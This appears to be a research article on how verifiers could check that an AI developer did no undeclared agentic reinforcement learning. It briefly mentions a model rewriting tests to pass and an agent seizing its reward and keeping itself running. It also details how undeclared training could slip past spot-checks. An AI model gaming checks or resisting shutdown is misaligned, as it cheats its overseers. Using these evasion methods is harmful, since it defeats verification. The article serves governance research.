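# Proving a declared training path versus ruling out undeclared reinforcement learning

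## What a tool-only agreement forbids and what a training record contains

Research on verifying AI training studies how an outsider can check the way a company built an AI model. The developer, called the prover, makes a claim about its training, and the verifier, perhaps a regulator, another government or an international inspectorate, checks it. Most of the technical methods deal with claims about things that happened, such as the claim that a developer produced a particular model from particular data by particular steps.

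Some proposed laws, treaties and voluntary commitments would allow AI systems that answer questions, write code or make predictions when a person asks, but forbid training general agents that pursue goals on their own. These are called tool-only agreements. To rely on one, the other parties need to know that a developer did not use agentic reinforcement learning. The developer does not establish this by proving how it could have trained one model.

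### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into predictions. Training changes the weights slightly at each of many steps. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet follow instructions reliably.

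Supervised fine-tuning applies the same next-token method to prompts paired with good responses, so that the model learns to answer in the expected form. Preference training often follows, in which people or other models compare responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those judgments, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and fine-tunes the language model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a program that checks the answer to a math problem. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model trained on, describes all of these methods.

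Real pipelines are longer, and they branch. The technical report on *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of openly documented models, describes pretraining, "midtraining", an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into the same models, describes a shared base and a shared round of fine-tuning, after which an instruction-following version and a reasoning version are trained separately. So a set of weights is built from earlier weights, and other models are often built from the same ones.

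In a September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sorts the reinforcement learning in current models into three kinds. The first is training in reasoning, where the model writes out a chain of thought before a checkable answer. The second is training for the approval of raters. The third is "agentic training", in which the model learns to complete tasks by using software and dealing with people.

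### One turn of the reinforcement learning loop

Suppose a model is asked to repair a short program that gives the wrong number of days for February in leap years. The model can open the file, edit it and run a set of tests.

It makes an attempt. It opens the file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message, changes another line, runs the tests again and stops. The record of this attempt is a rollout. The scoring program gives 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 if any fails. Because the model picks its words partly at random, four attempts go four different ways; say that one succeeds and three fail. The average score is 0.25, so the successful rollout did better than average by 0.75 and each of the others did worse by 0.25. The update then moves the weights by an amount proportional to

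(1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) ∇ log π(rolloutᵢ)

where N is the number of rollouts (four), Rᵢ the score of each, b the baseline (the average, 0.25) and π the probability that the model, with its present weights, writes what it wrote in that rollout. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability fastest. Everything the model did in the successful attempt becomes more likely, and everything it did in the failures becomes a little less so. With the new weights the loop starts again. This is REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms of the type, and newer ones refine it without changing the three parts: rollout, score, update.

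Nobody showed the model how to fix the bug, and the score doesn't depend on how the model makes the tests pass. A rollout that rewrites the tests to always pass also earns a 1.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, formally describes both this and preference training as decision problems and compares them part by part. T is the number of steps in an episode.

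| | Single-step training | Agentic reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | One prompt; the episode ends after one response (T = 1) | A changing situation that the model sees only in part (T > 1) |
| Possible actions | Text | Text, tool calls, actions that alter the environment |
| What follows an action | The end of the episode | A new state, partly a matter of chance |
| Reward | One score for the response, r(a) | A score for completing the task, sometimes with partial scores on the way |
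| What training maximizes | E[r(a)] | E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] |

In the last row, E is the average over what the model might do, s and a are the state and action at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum is important because a model trained on it gains from an early action that earns nothing by itself but leads to a reward ten steps later. When T = 1, there are no later steps, so training can't reward an action this way.

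Agentic reinforcement learning means training that rewards a model for the results of multi-step action in an environment. Under the survey's definition, training is still single-step when a model writes twenty pages of reasoning before giving one math answer, because nothing outside the model responds until it has finished. If the model consults a search engine once along the way, the episode has two steps. A treaty that banned all reinforcement learning would cover most preference training, while one that banned every episode with more than one step (T > 1) would cover even the episode with a single search. Drafters would have to choose which training to ban, and that choice would determine what the verifier has to look for.

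Reinforcement learning is also unusual in that one part of the system generates rollouts and another computes the updates. Generating a rollout is the same operation as using the model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that generating rollouts dominated both running time and energy in the Olmo 3 work.

### Who proposes a tool-only rule, and why

An early and blunt version came from Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science*. They start with an advanced system whose objective is to maximize its reward. People may eventually withhold that reward. If the system can prevent this, it has a strong incentive to do so, and to deceive people in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from reinforcement learning to any agent that plans over a long horizon. They also doubt that testing would help, since tests are unlikely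 to bring out these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. They conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents at all, and should strictly control the resources for building them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead of agents. It would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, without acting to achieve goals. The paper envisions it as a tool for human scientists, a guardrail that checks the proposed actions of other AI systems, and an aid to research on more advanced AI. The paper's case against agents rests largely on the loop described above. A developer may write down the wrong goal, as with the tests that a model can rewrite. A model may learn a goal that fits the training tasks but differs from the intended one elsewhere.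 Or it may gain control of the scoring mechanism, in which case, the paper argues, its best strategy is to keep itself running and give itself the maximum score.

By July 2026 LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, had developed the idea into a formal safety case. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes training that never rewards the system for the real-world consequences of its answers, only for how well its hypotheses explain the data. In the February example, by contrast, only the consequence counts towards the reward.

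Anthony Aguirre (2023) approached the issue through policy and called for closing the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. The website *Keep The Future Human* uses the term "Tool AI" for what it recommends society build instead. Its measures include tracking computing power and setting hard caps on it.

A ban on one training method does not completely serve these aims. LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the project, acknowledges that developers can easily make a model goal-directed by other means, including instruction tuning and "scaffolding", which is software that repeatedly calls a model and carries out what it writes. Even the Scientist AI is open to this, because the guarantees in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the paper behind its safety case, do not rule out using the predictor inside an agentic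 system. Bengio thinks pretraining also makes models more goal-directed, because they imitate text written by people with goals.

A training rule is attractive because it is easier to check than a limit on autonomy. Autonomy comes in degrees, and two inspectors can disagree about whether a product has too much of it. A training run has a beginning and an end, uses particular chips for a particular time, and can leave a record. A serious tool-only agreement would probably include rules on scaffolding as well, but a verifier could not determine from evidence about training whether a developer obeyed them.

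### Three forms of the rule

A fictional developer makes the alternatives easier to compare. Dunmore has 10,000 AI chips. Each performs an effective 4×10^14 operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100, so the whole cluster manages 4×10^18. Dunmore has one model to certify, with 100 billion parameters (another word for weights) and 15 trillion tokens of training text. A standard rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token:

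6 × 10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 9×10^24 operations

At full speed that takes 2.25 million seconds, or 26 days. Dunmore declares only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning uses a few billion tokens, which add less than 0.1% to the total.

A tool-only agreement could put any of three rules on Dunmore.

The narrowest tool-only agreement forbids agentic reinforcement learning in the lineage of a released model. The lineage includes all the earlier models and data its weights derive from, including any models that generated training data. Dunmore could still train agents in its laboratory, as long as nothing from them reached the product. This protects customers and the public from one route to a released agent. It does little to address the concern of Cohen and colleagues, who object to building such agents, not just to selling them.

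A second rule forbids reinforcement learning anywhere at the developer. This rule fits the worry much better, but it is far harder to check, because one employee could break it with an afternoon experiment on a tiny model and leave almost no trace.

The third forbids it only above some amount of computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that shows what such a rule might look like, although the treaty aims at a general halt and not at agents in particular. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and, for models that predate the treaty, further training above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 need approval and may use only techniques on an official whitelist. If that list left out agentic reinforcement learning,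 the treaty would contain a tool-only rule with a threshold of 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps all three figures.

These are small numbers for Dunmore, whose cluster performs 10^22 operations in about 42 minutes, 10^23 in seven hours and 10^24 in just under three days. Its certified model is nine times over the draft's absolute limit, so Dunmore's agreement must allow training at this scale and restrict the kind of training instead. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model of 2025, at about 4×10^24 operations, a little under half of Dunmore's figure.

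A threshold for reinforcement learning could count the operations spent on both generating rollouts and updating the model, or only those spent on updates. Generation can take far more operations than updates, so the same run could be well below the limit if only updates count and well above it if generation counts too.

### The record and the two claims

Dunmore can give the verifier a training transcript. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking large training runs through the chips that perform them, and its scheme has the developer keep a transcript for every model it trains. The transcript contains the training data, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints. To repeat the computation, a verifier also needs the starting weights and the random seeds, which are the numbers that fix every random choice in training. Dunmore need not hand all this over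 in readable form, because it can give the verifier commitments, which are cryptographic hashes that fix a file at a given time without revealing it. The verifier then re-runs parts of the transcript, in a protocol called proof-of-learning, to test whether the training steps produce the results Dunmore claims. If they do, the resulting weights are called certified weights.

Shavit expects a verifier to be able to use such a transcript to establish the total computing used, the nature of the data, and the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning, among other properties. For a recorded run, that fraction is close to what a verifier needs to know under a tool-only agreement, though the verifier would still have to separate agentic reinforcement learning from other kinds.

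The difficulty lies with runs that are not on the record. Write W for Dunmore's certified weights. The transcript claim is that there exist declared steps that yield W:

∃ S : S is declared, and S yields W

The agreement claim is that, for every run the developer made, that run was not agentic reinforcement learning:

∀ r ∈ R : r is not agentic reinforcement learning

R is the set of runs, and each of the three rules defines it differently. Under the developer-wide rule, R contains every run Dunmore ever carried out. Under the lineage rule, it contains only the runs from which a released model descends, wherever they took place. Under the threshold rule, it contains only Dunmore's runs above the limit.

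The claim about S can be true while the claim about R is false. For example, Dunmore could train W exactly as declared and prove it, then copy W the following night and give the copy seven hours of agentic reinforcement learning on the full cluster. That would take about 10^23 operations, or roughly one percent of the original training compute. The transcript would still contain no false statement for the verifier to find, because it describes W and the new agent has different weights.

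This is a familiar problem in arms control. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call it an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show what a particular team has been working on, but can hardly show that no other team exists. They point to three ways inspectors cope. Inspectors build their work around declarations, which are finite in number and concrete enough to check. They also look for omissions and inconsistencies. Finally, they rely on limits to inputs such as computing power, since the more of it the declared work accounts for, the less remains for anything else.

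The use of limited inputs suggests how a proof about S could contribute to a proof about R. If the verifier had a complete list of Dunmore's runs, it could check the "for every run" condition by checking a finite number of transcripts one at a time. Shavit describes the approach similarly, as proving that a forbidden run did not happen "in part by proving which other training runs *were* done". The proof would also have to show that the list is complete, which no transcript can do.

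### Five conditions that connect the claims

For Dunmore, five things have to be true before the proof about W supports the agreement claim.

1. The declared steps reproduce W. Someone who starts from the declared weights and follows the transcript arrives at the certified model, within whatever margin of error the protocol allows.
2. The declared steps are the real history of W. That a path leads to W does not mean that Dunmore took it. The company might have reached W in some other way and composed a plausible record afterward.
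3. The lineage is clean. Dunmore declares only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but the responses in its fine-tuning set could come from another model that did go through agentic reinforcement learning. Training on model-written text is ordinary practice: the Olmo 3 developers spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours on generating synthetic data, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports.
4. The deployed models are W. Customers reach a model through an app or a programming interface and never see its weights, so Dunmore could certify one model and serve another.
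5. Nobody trained a copy of W further on any of Dunmore's chips. This is the condition that the seven-hour run breaks.

Any of them can fail while the others hold, and a check that settles one may be no help with another. For example, a perfect re-execution of the transcript doesn't show which model answers customers' questions.

The rules also depend on the conditions to different degrees. If the agreement covers only the lineage of released models, the verifier can ignore a copy of W that Dunmore trained further and kept in the laboratory, but not one that it released. The developer-wide rule requires more than the fifth condition states, because Dunmore could train an agent without using W, for example by starting from a model downloaded from the internet. The verifier then has to account for everything the chips did, whatever weights were on them. A threshold allows gaps in that account,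 provided that they could not add up to one run above the limit. With the limit at 10^23 operations, seven unexplained hours on the full cluster would be too many, as would seventy hours on a tenth of it.

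## What a valid training transcript establishes

The first of the five conditions is the easiest to check because the verifier can work from the record. The value of a pass depends mostly on how much of the declared path the verifier retraces and how closely the results must match the record.

### Re-running parts of the record

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues worked out the basic protocol in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly for ownership disputes, in which two companies claim the same model and the one that trained it needs to prove it. They also had in mind outsourced training, where a company rents other people's computers and wants to know that they did the work.

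The developer trains as usual and keeps a log. For every step, the log lists which training examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far a step moves the weights. Every k steps, the developer saves a full copy of the weights. After training, the developer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it, and can publish it with a timestamp.

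The choice of k is a compromise between storage and precision. If Dunmore saves 10,000 checkpoints over its 26-day run, it saves one every 225 seconds, or every 1.5 billion tokens. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes 200 gigabytes and the whole set takes two petabytes. Language-model optimizers also keep running averages of past updates, and a re-run that starts without them will drift from the original, so in practice the checkpoints would be larger. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the training behind scientific results, includes this optimizer state in its checkpoints.

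A segment is the stretch of training between two checkpoints. Before re-running any segments, the verifier checks the starting weights. If the developer started from random numbers, a statistical test shows whether the weights look like draws from the declared distribution. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

The verifier then measures how far the weights moved in each segment, ranks the segments within each epoch (one full pass through the training data), and re-runs the few that moved furthest. To re-run a segment that begins at step t, the verifier loads the recorded weights Wₜ, repeats k steps with the recorded batches and settings, and arrives at weights W′ₜ₊ₖ. The segment passes if

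d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. The condition asserts that the declared data and settings lead from one recorded checkpoint to within δ of the next.

### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

Two honest runs of the same computation rarely agree exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and AI chips vary that order from run to run. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so the differences build up.

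Jia and colleagues measured the effect by training two image classifiers for 200 epochs of 390 steps each, then repeating the training from the same starting weights with the same batches. They divided the distance between the original and the re-run by the distance between two independently trained models, so a value near 1 means the re-run ended up about as far from the original as an unrelated model would.

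After a single step, the discrepancy was about 0.001 for the smaller classifier and 0.002 for the larger. After the full 78,000 steps, it was 0.955 and 0.815. Software settings that force the chips to add in a fixed order lowered it to 0.569 for the smaller classifier but did not reduce it for the larger. A verifier therefore can't check a long run by repeating it from start to finish, even with unlimited computing power, unless the developer has first made the computation exactly repeatable. Checking the run in segments works because each re-run starts from recorded weights. With one checkpoint per epoch, the discrepancy stayed well below 1.

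The tolerance δ has to be larger than the error that hardware produces in honest training and smaller than the distance between unrelated models, which leaves a wide range. As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues suggest the average size of a few training updates, and they mention that a law could prescribe acceptable values. The choice matters for a tool-only agreement because undeclared training that moves the weights by less than δ passes even if the verifier re-runs the segment that contains it.

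Later protocols, including *SciCheck*, measure the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. This helps late in training, when developers usually lower the learning rate and an entire segment may move the weights less than a fixed δ. A developer could then skip the segment, or replace it with a different change of the same size, and still pass a test that uses the fixed δ.

Jia and colleagues also designed the protocol to stop someone from claiming a model without spending the resources to train it, so they count an attack as a success only if it takes fewer resources than honest training. That definition excludes a developer that hides agentic reinforcement learning, who is willing to do all the declared training and the hidden training as well. The early protocols have not held up even under that definition, since researchers have found ways to produce false proofs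 that pass with fewer resources than honest training.

### Testing whether a checkpoint has seen its data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a harder goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer has to convince the verifier which data produced the weights, and the protocol should withstand any computationally feasible attack, even one that takes a lot of compute. They tested their protocol against the attacks they knew of and presented it as an opening proposal, but they don't claim to have proved that it meets this standard.

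Their first addition takes away the developer's choice of random seed. The developer computes the seed from the training data itself:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the pieces of training data, H is a cryptographic hash function, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, so that it can run the same data more than once. The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. If Dunmore changes a single character in one document, it gets a different seed and a completely different order. Dunmore therefore can't watch the weights develop and then write training examples to move them toward the values it wants, which makes it harder to find another declared path to the same weights.

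The second addition is a cheap test that the verifier can apply to every segment. Language models briefly remember what they have just read. The test uses the loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts a text better. For a text d and a checkpoint W,

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out texts) − (loss on d)

measures how much better the model predicts d than texts it never trained on. In the experiments, M jumped at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained d, and then slowly faded. The verifier can look for these jumps.

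Suppose the verifier samples 100 texts that Dunmore lists for one segment and counts how many show a jump above the median for all the training data. If the list is wrong, the count should be about 50. A wrong list would produce a count of 70 or more only about once in 25,000 tries.

The test only requires running the model, which takes about a third as much compute per text as training on it. The verifier samples 1% of the data and needs about four loss calculations for each sampled text, so the total is 4 × 0.01 × ⅓, or 1.3% of the compute used for training. For Dunmore, that would be a little over eight hours on the full cluster.

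### What the experiments caught and missed

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also looked at checkpoints of three public Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The Pythia developers had published the exact order of the training data.

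One experiment joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another, as a developer might do to hide what happened before the join. The weights jumped at that point, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data used before it. Another experiment fabricated checkpoints by averaging between two real ones. The loss on held-out text looked normal, but the expected jumps in memorization were missing.

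Choi and colleagues also simulated a developer that skips part of its declared data. The verifier can estimate how much is missing because the model memorizes skipped texts no more than held-out ones. The verifier sets a cutoff at the memorization score that a tenth of held-out texts fall below. Texts the model trained on rarely fall below it, so if 5% of the declared texts do, the developer skipped at most about half of them. The researchers removed 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, and could distinguish each case from honest training by computing the estimate on 1% of the data.

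Added data was much harder to detect. In a single segment, Choi and colleagues trained on 50% more web text than declared, or on 5% more data in the form of GitHub code. The memory test detected neither addition, because the verifier can only test texts it knows about. Both additions moved the weights further than in neighboring segments, which would lead a verifier to re-run the segment and find the mismatch. But Choi and colleagues concede that their defenses would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The defenses would also miss small direct changes to the weights, and perhaps a developer that secretly lowers the learning rate to keep the movement small.

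For a tool-only agreement, the verifier mainly needs to detect added training data. If Dunmore had secretly used agentic reinforcement learning in training W, the rollouts would be additional training text that the verifier has never seen. The declared data could all be genuine, and the checkpoints would show the expected memorization of it. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) make the same criticism of memorization tests in general, saying the tests have low detection rates for added data.

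Timing may make this worse, because developers usually do reinforcement learning at the end of training. The memory effect weakened toward the end of training in the smallest Pythia model, though it was still clear in the largest.

### How many checks are enough

The verifier can't afford to re-run everything, so it has to sample. If a fraction f of the segments is false, a randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − f. The chance that n independent choices all land on genuine segments is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is

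1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment, which happens only if the error exceeds the tolerance. It also assumes that the developer couldn't predict which segments would be re-run. In SciCheck, the developer first commits to its checkpoints with a Merkle tree, which fixes many files with a single hash and lets the developer later reveal any one of them and prove it hasn't changed. A number that didn't exist at the time of the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, then determines which segments are re-run.

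Suppose the verifier re-runs 300 of Dunmore's 10,000 segments. That takes 3% of the original training compute, or about 19 hours on a cluster the size of Dunmore's and about eight days on one a tenth the size.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 95% | about 300 |
| 30 (0.3%) | 59% | about 950 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 26% | about 2,600 |
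| 1 (0.01%) | 3% | 9,500 |

The last column assumes that the verifier never picks the same segment twice. If only one segment is false, the verifier would have to repeat nearly the entire training run.

An undeclared stretch of training can easily fit into one false segment, which can be longer than the segments around it. The log records steps, not the time between checkpoints. Dunmore could pause after checkpoint 9,000, give the model seven hours of agentic reinforcement learning, carry on, and save the result as checkpoint 9,001. In the log, this would look like any other segment, and it would have a 97% chance of escaping 300 random checks. The formula depends on how many segments are false, not on how much training they hide.

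If seven hours of extra training move the weights further than 225 seconds of ordinary training, the false segment will rank near the top by weight change, and a verifier who checks the largest changes first will find it almost at once. Dunmore could spread the extra training over many segments so that none stands out, but random checks would then be very likely to catch at least one. With 1,000 false segments, the chance that 300 random checks miss them all is about 2 in 100 trillion.

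A stretch that is both concentrated and gentle gets past both checks. If it moves the weights no further than an ordinary segment does, a verifier who re-runs only the segments with the largest changes will never pick it, which is worse than a 3% chance. Choi and colleagues' combined protocol therefore includes both suspicious-looking segments and randomly chosen ones. They also compare each segment with its neighbors. For Dunmore, this is better than ranking segments within an epoch. Large language models often see most of their data only once, so the whole run may be a single epoch, and the largest changes could all come from a period when the learning rate was high.

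A sensible verifier would also re-run some segments every time, regardless of the random selection, such as the last one before W and the transition from pretraining to fine-tuning. This adds almost no computation and removes the most convenient places to hide undeclared training.

A developer can also keep finer records. In Liu and Sharma's system, the developer's software adds an entry to a signed chain after every update. Each entry contains compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, and the fingerprint at the end of one update must match the one at the start of the next. The system replays a random selection of updates. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

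With such a chain, a developer can no longer hide a seven-hour detour between two checkpoints 225 seconds apart, and would have to pass it off as one or more declared updates. Liu and Sharma prove an upper limit on the chance that a record with a given number of invalid updates passes the check. However, their practical version relies on scrambled software running on the developer's own machines, and they assume the developer can't forge its behavior. That assumption may be reasonable for the version's intended use, a public leaderboard of research models, but a government checking a rival's data center would probably want stronger assurance.

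### Proofs that keep the training secret

All of these methods require the verifier to handle the developer's weights, data and code, at least for the segments it checks. Few companies would hand these to a foreign inspectorate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing the re-running in a data center that both sides trust. This would let them verify practically every property of a training run, but someone would have to build the data center and keep both sides confident in it.

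A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof also lets the verifier check that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. The developer first turns the computation into a very long list of equations, then proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Checking the proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow.

In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey from November, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe the state of the art, citing a system that proves single steps of fine-tuning for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The system uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-center GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. When Xia, Xu and Wang tested the system themselves, proving a step for the 13-billion-parameter model took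 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has.

These proofs take so much computing power and memory for two main reasons. First, the proof has to account for every intermediate number in the computation, which for one step of a 7-billion-parameter model required 2.9 terabytes of memory allocations, spread over the layers. Second, most proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the developer has to prove a translated version of the computation. For training, the translation is also a weakness because the verifier wants to know what the chips did, and the proof covers a slightly different computation.

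### A design for pretraining

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that none of this rules out proofs for the largest models. Their June design covers dense pretraining, in which the model uses every weight to process every token.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's architecture, its starting weights and its dataset.
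2. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step and publish the hashes. Devices on the network cables, which the auditor controls, independently hash the data that passes between machines.
3. The auditor picks a step and asks about particular numbers in it. The developer repeats that part of the computation from stored weights and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the numbers agree with the published hashes and with the declared procedure.

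Most of the savings come from step 3, because the proof covers only a sample of the numbers. The same sampling formula applies to the entries within a single table of results. If 1% of the entries are wrong, 4,605 random checks miss them all with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The design also avoids the translation problem by proving the rounded arithmetic that the chips performed. This requires exactly repeatable training, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2% in reported measurements. Exact repeatability would also eliminate the tolerance δ and anything a developer could hide within it.

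For a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million, they estimate the total cost at 2% to 10% of the budget. An earlier estimate put the cost of cryptographic proof of training at around 500,000 times the cost of the training. Proving one complete step would still take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000, so they suggest only ten such proofs in a run of 100,000 steps, along with about 10,600 smaller ones. Most of the smaller proofs cover a single operation. Even if every proof fell on a different step, they would check some part of only about a tenth of the steps, so a single false step would probably go undetected.

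The network devices partly make up for this. They count the exchanges between machines throughout training, and the published record has one entry per declared step, so extra steps on the cluster would make the total wrong. Detecting them this way requires no sampling. In Dunmore's case, seven hours of undeclared training between two checkpoints would be hard to miss if it was spread across several machines, since the devices can't detect traffic inside a single machine.

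Another feature of the design comes close to what a tool-only agreement needs. At the start of a run, the developer can commit to limits that every later proof enforces. The main example is a limit on total computing, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also list the absence of a reinforcement learning phase. If this feature works, Dunmore could prove that the committed run contained no such phase. That is a much stronger claim than a spot-check of segments supports, although it still covers only one run.

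None of this exists yet as a working system, and the costs are estimates, apart from a few measurements on smaller models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Their target for a first demonstration is a million-parameter model, 100,000 times smaller than Dunmore's.

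### Why reinforcement learning is harder to prove

Reinforcement learning is another of the thirteen problems. A developer can commit to pretraining data before the run begins, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its training data during the run. To prove such a run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the developer commit to the random seeds behind each rollout, prove that the model produced those rollouts, and prove that the rewards followed the declared rule. If another model assigns the rewards, that model needs a proof too. They recommend starting with math and code problems, where a fixed program does the scoring. The protocol of Choi and colleagues doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because a seed can't depend on data that doesn't exist yet.

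This gap doesn't affect Dunmore, which declares no reinforcement learning. It becomes a problem if the agreement forbids agentic reinforcement learning but allows other kinds. A developer might declare a round of reinforcement learning on math problems, with one answer per problem and no tools. The verifier could re-run the weight updates from logged rollouts, but would have trouble establishing that the rollouts came from the declared model and task. With today's methods, a ban on all reinforcement learning is easier to verify from transcripts than a ban on only agentic reinforcement learning.

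### Proving the steps and proving the result

Complete proofs are closer to feasible for fine-tuning. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) prove that a released model came from public starting weights by a declared program on committed data. They prove every step rather than a sample, so one false step makes the proof fail. They fold all the proofs into a single certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

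The reported proving time is 17 to 31 seconds per step, so 10,000 steps at 25 seconds each would take about three days. Like the system in the survey, this one trains only a small add-on, and it uses simplified arithmetic that makes the model slightly worse at predicting text. Dunmore's fine-tuning changes all 100 billion weights and would take far more computation to prove.

Akgül and colleagues describe the cryptographic part as proving "the existence of a legitimate gradient-based path" from the starting weights to the released model. This is almost exactly the transcript claim, ∃ S. Proving every step removes the uncertainty left by checking only a sample and gives the verifier little reason to doubt the result, but the result is still only a claim about S.

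Other proofs with similar names cover much less. Xia and colleagues distinguish proofs that each update step ran as declared from proofs that certify some property of training, and they treat proofs that a model produced a particular output as a separate class. A proof of the second type may show, for example, that the developer added a declared amount of random noise to protect privacy, or it may concern only the finished model.

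*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) belongs to the last group, even though PoT stands for "proof of training". The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it. Because the developer commits first, it can't tune the model to the test. The computation required doesn't depend on how long training took. For the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, proving took 131 seconds and checking took less than half a second.

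Liang and colleagues say they leave the training steps out of the proof because including them would be too slow. An auditor can use the result to confirm that a model is as capable as its developer claims, or to compare it with an earlier checkpoint. The result is almost useless for a tool-only agreement, because a model that went through agentic reinforcement learning can predict the auditor's text just as well as one that didn't. An agreement that accepts a "proof of training" would need to specify that the proof covers the training steps.

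## Whether the declared path is the one actually taken

If the verifier re-runs every segment of Dunmore's transcript and they all pass, the first condition holds, because the declared steps lead to W. The second condition, that Dunmore actually took those steps, is a claim about the past, and W alone may not be enough to verify it.

A simple model such as linear regression has one best fit to its data, and any sensible training procedure ends up close to it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on how close a model is to that optimum, so the proof doesn't require a training history. A large language model has no single optimum of this kind, and its weights depend much more on the training path, though researchers disagree about how much more.

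Proof-of-learning mostly avoided the problem because its inventors had thieves in mind, who have only the finished weights and would have to fabricate the entire series of checkpoints. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a dishonest developer has a much easier task. It has the true log of its own run, so it only has to alter the steps it wants to conceal, and the rest will pass because they are genuine.

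### Two batches, one update

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 1, and predicts y as wx. Its loss on an example is ½(wx − y)², so the gradient is (wx − y)x. Each training step subtracts from w the average gradient times the learning rate.

| Batch | Examples (x, y) | Gradients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) and (2, 4) | −2 and −4 | −3 |
| B | (1, 4) and (3, 4) | −3 and −3 | −3 |

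With a learning rate of 0.1, batches A and B both move w from 1 to 1.3. If a log contains those two checkpoints and lists batch B, re-running the logged step will reproduce the second checkpoint exactly, even if the developer used batch A.

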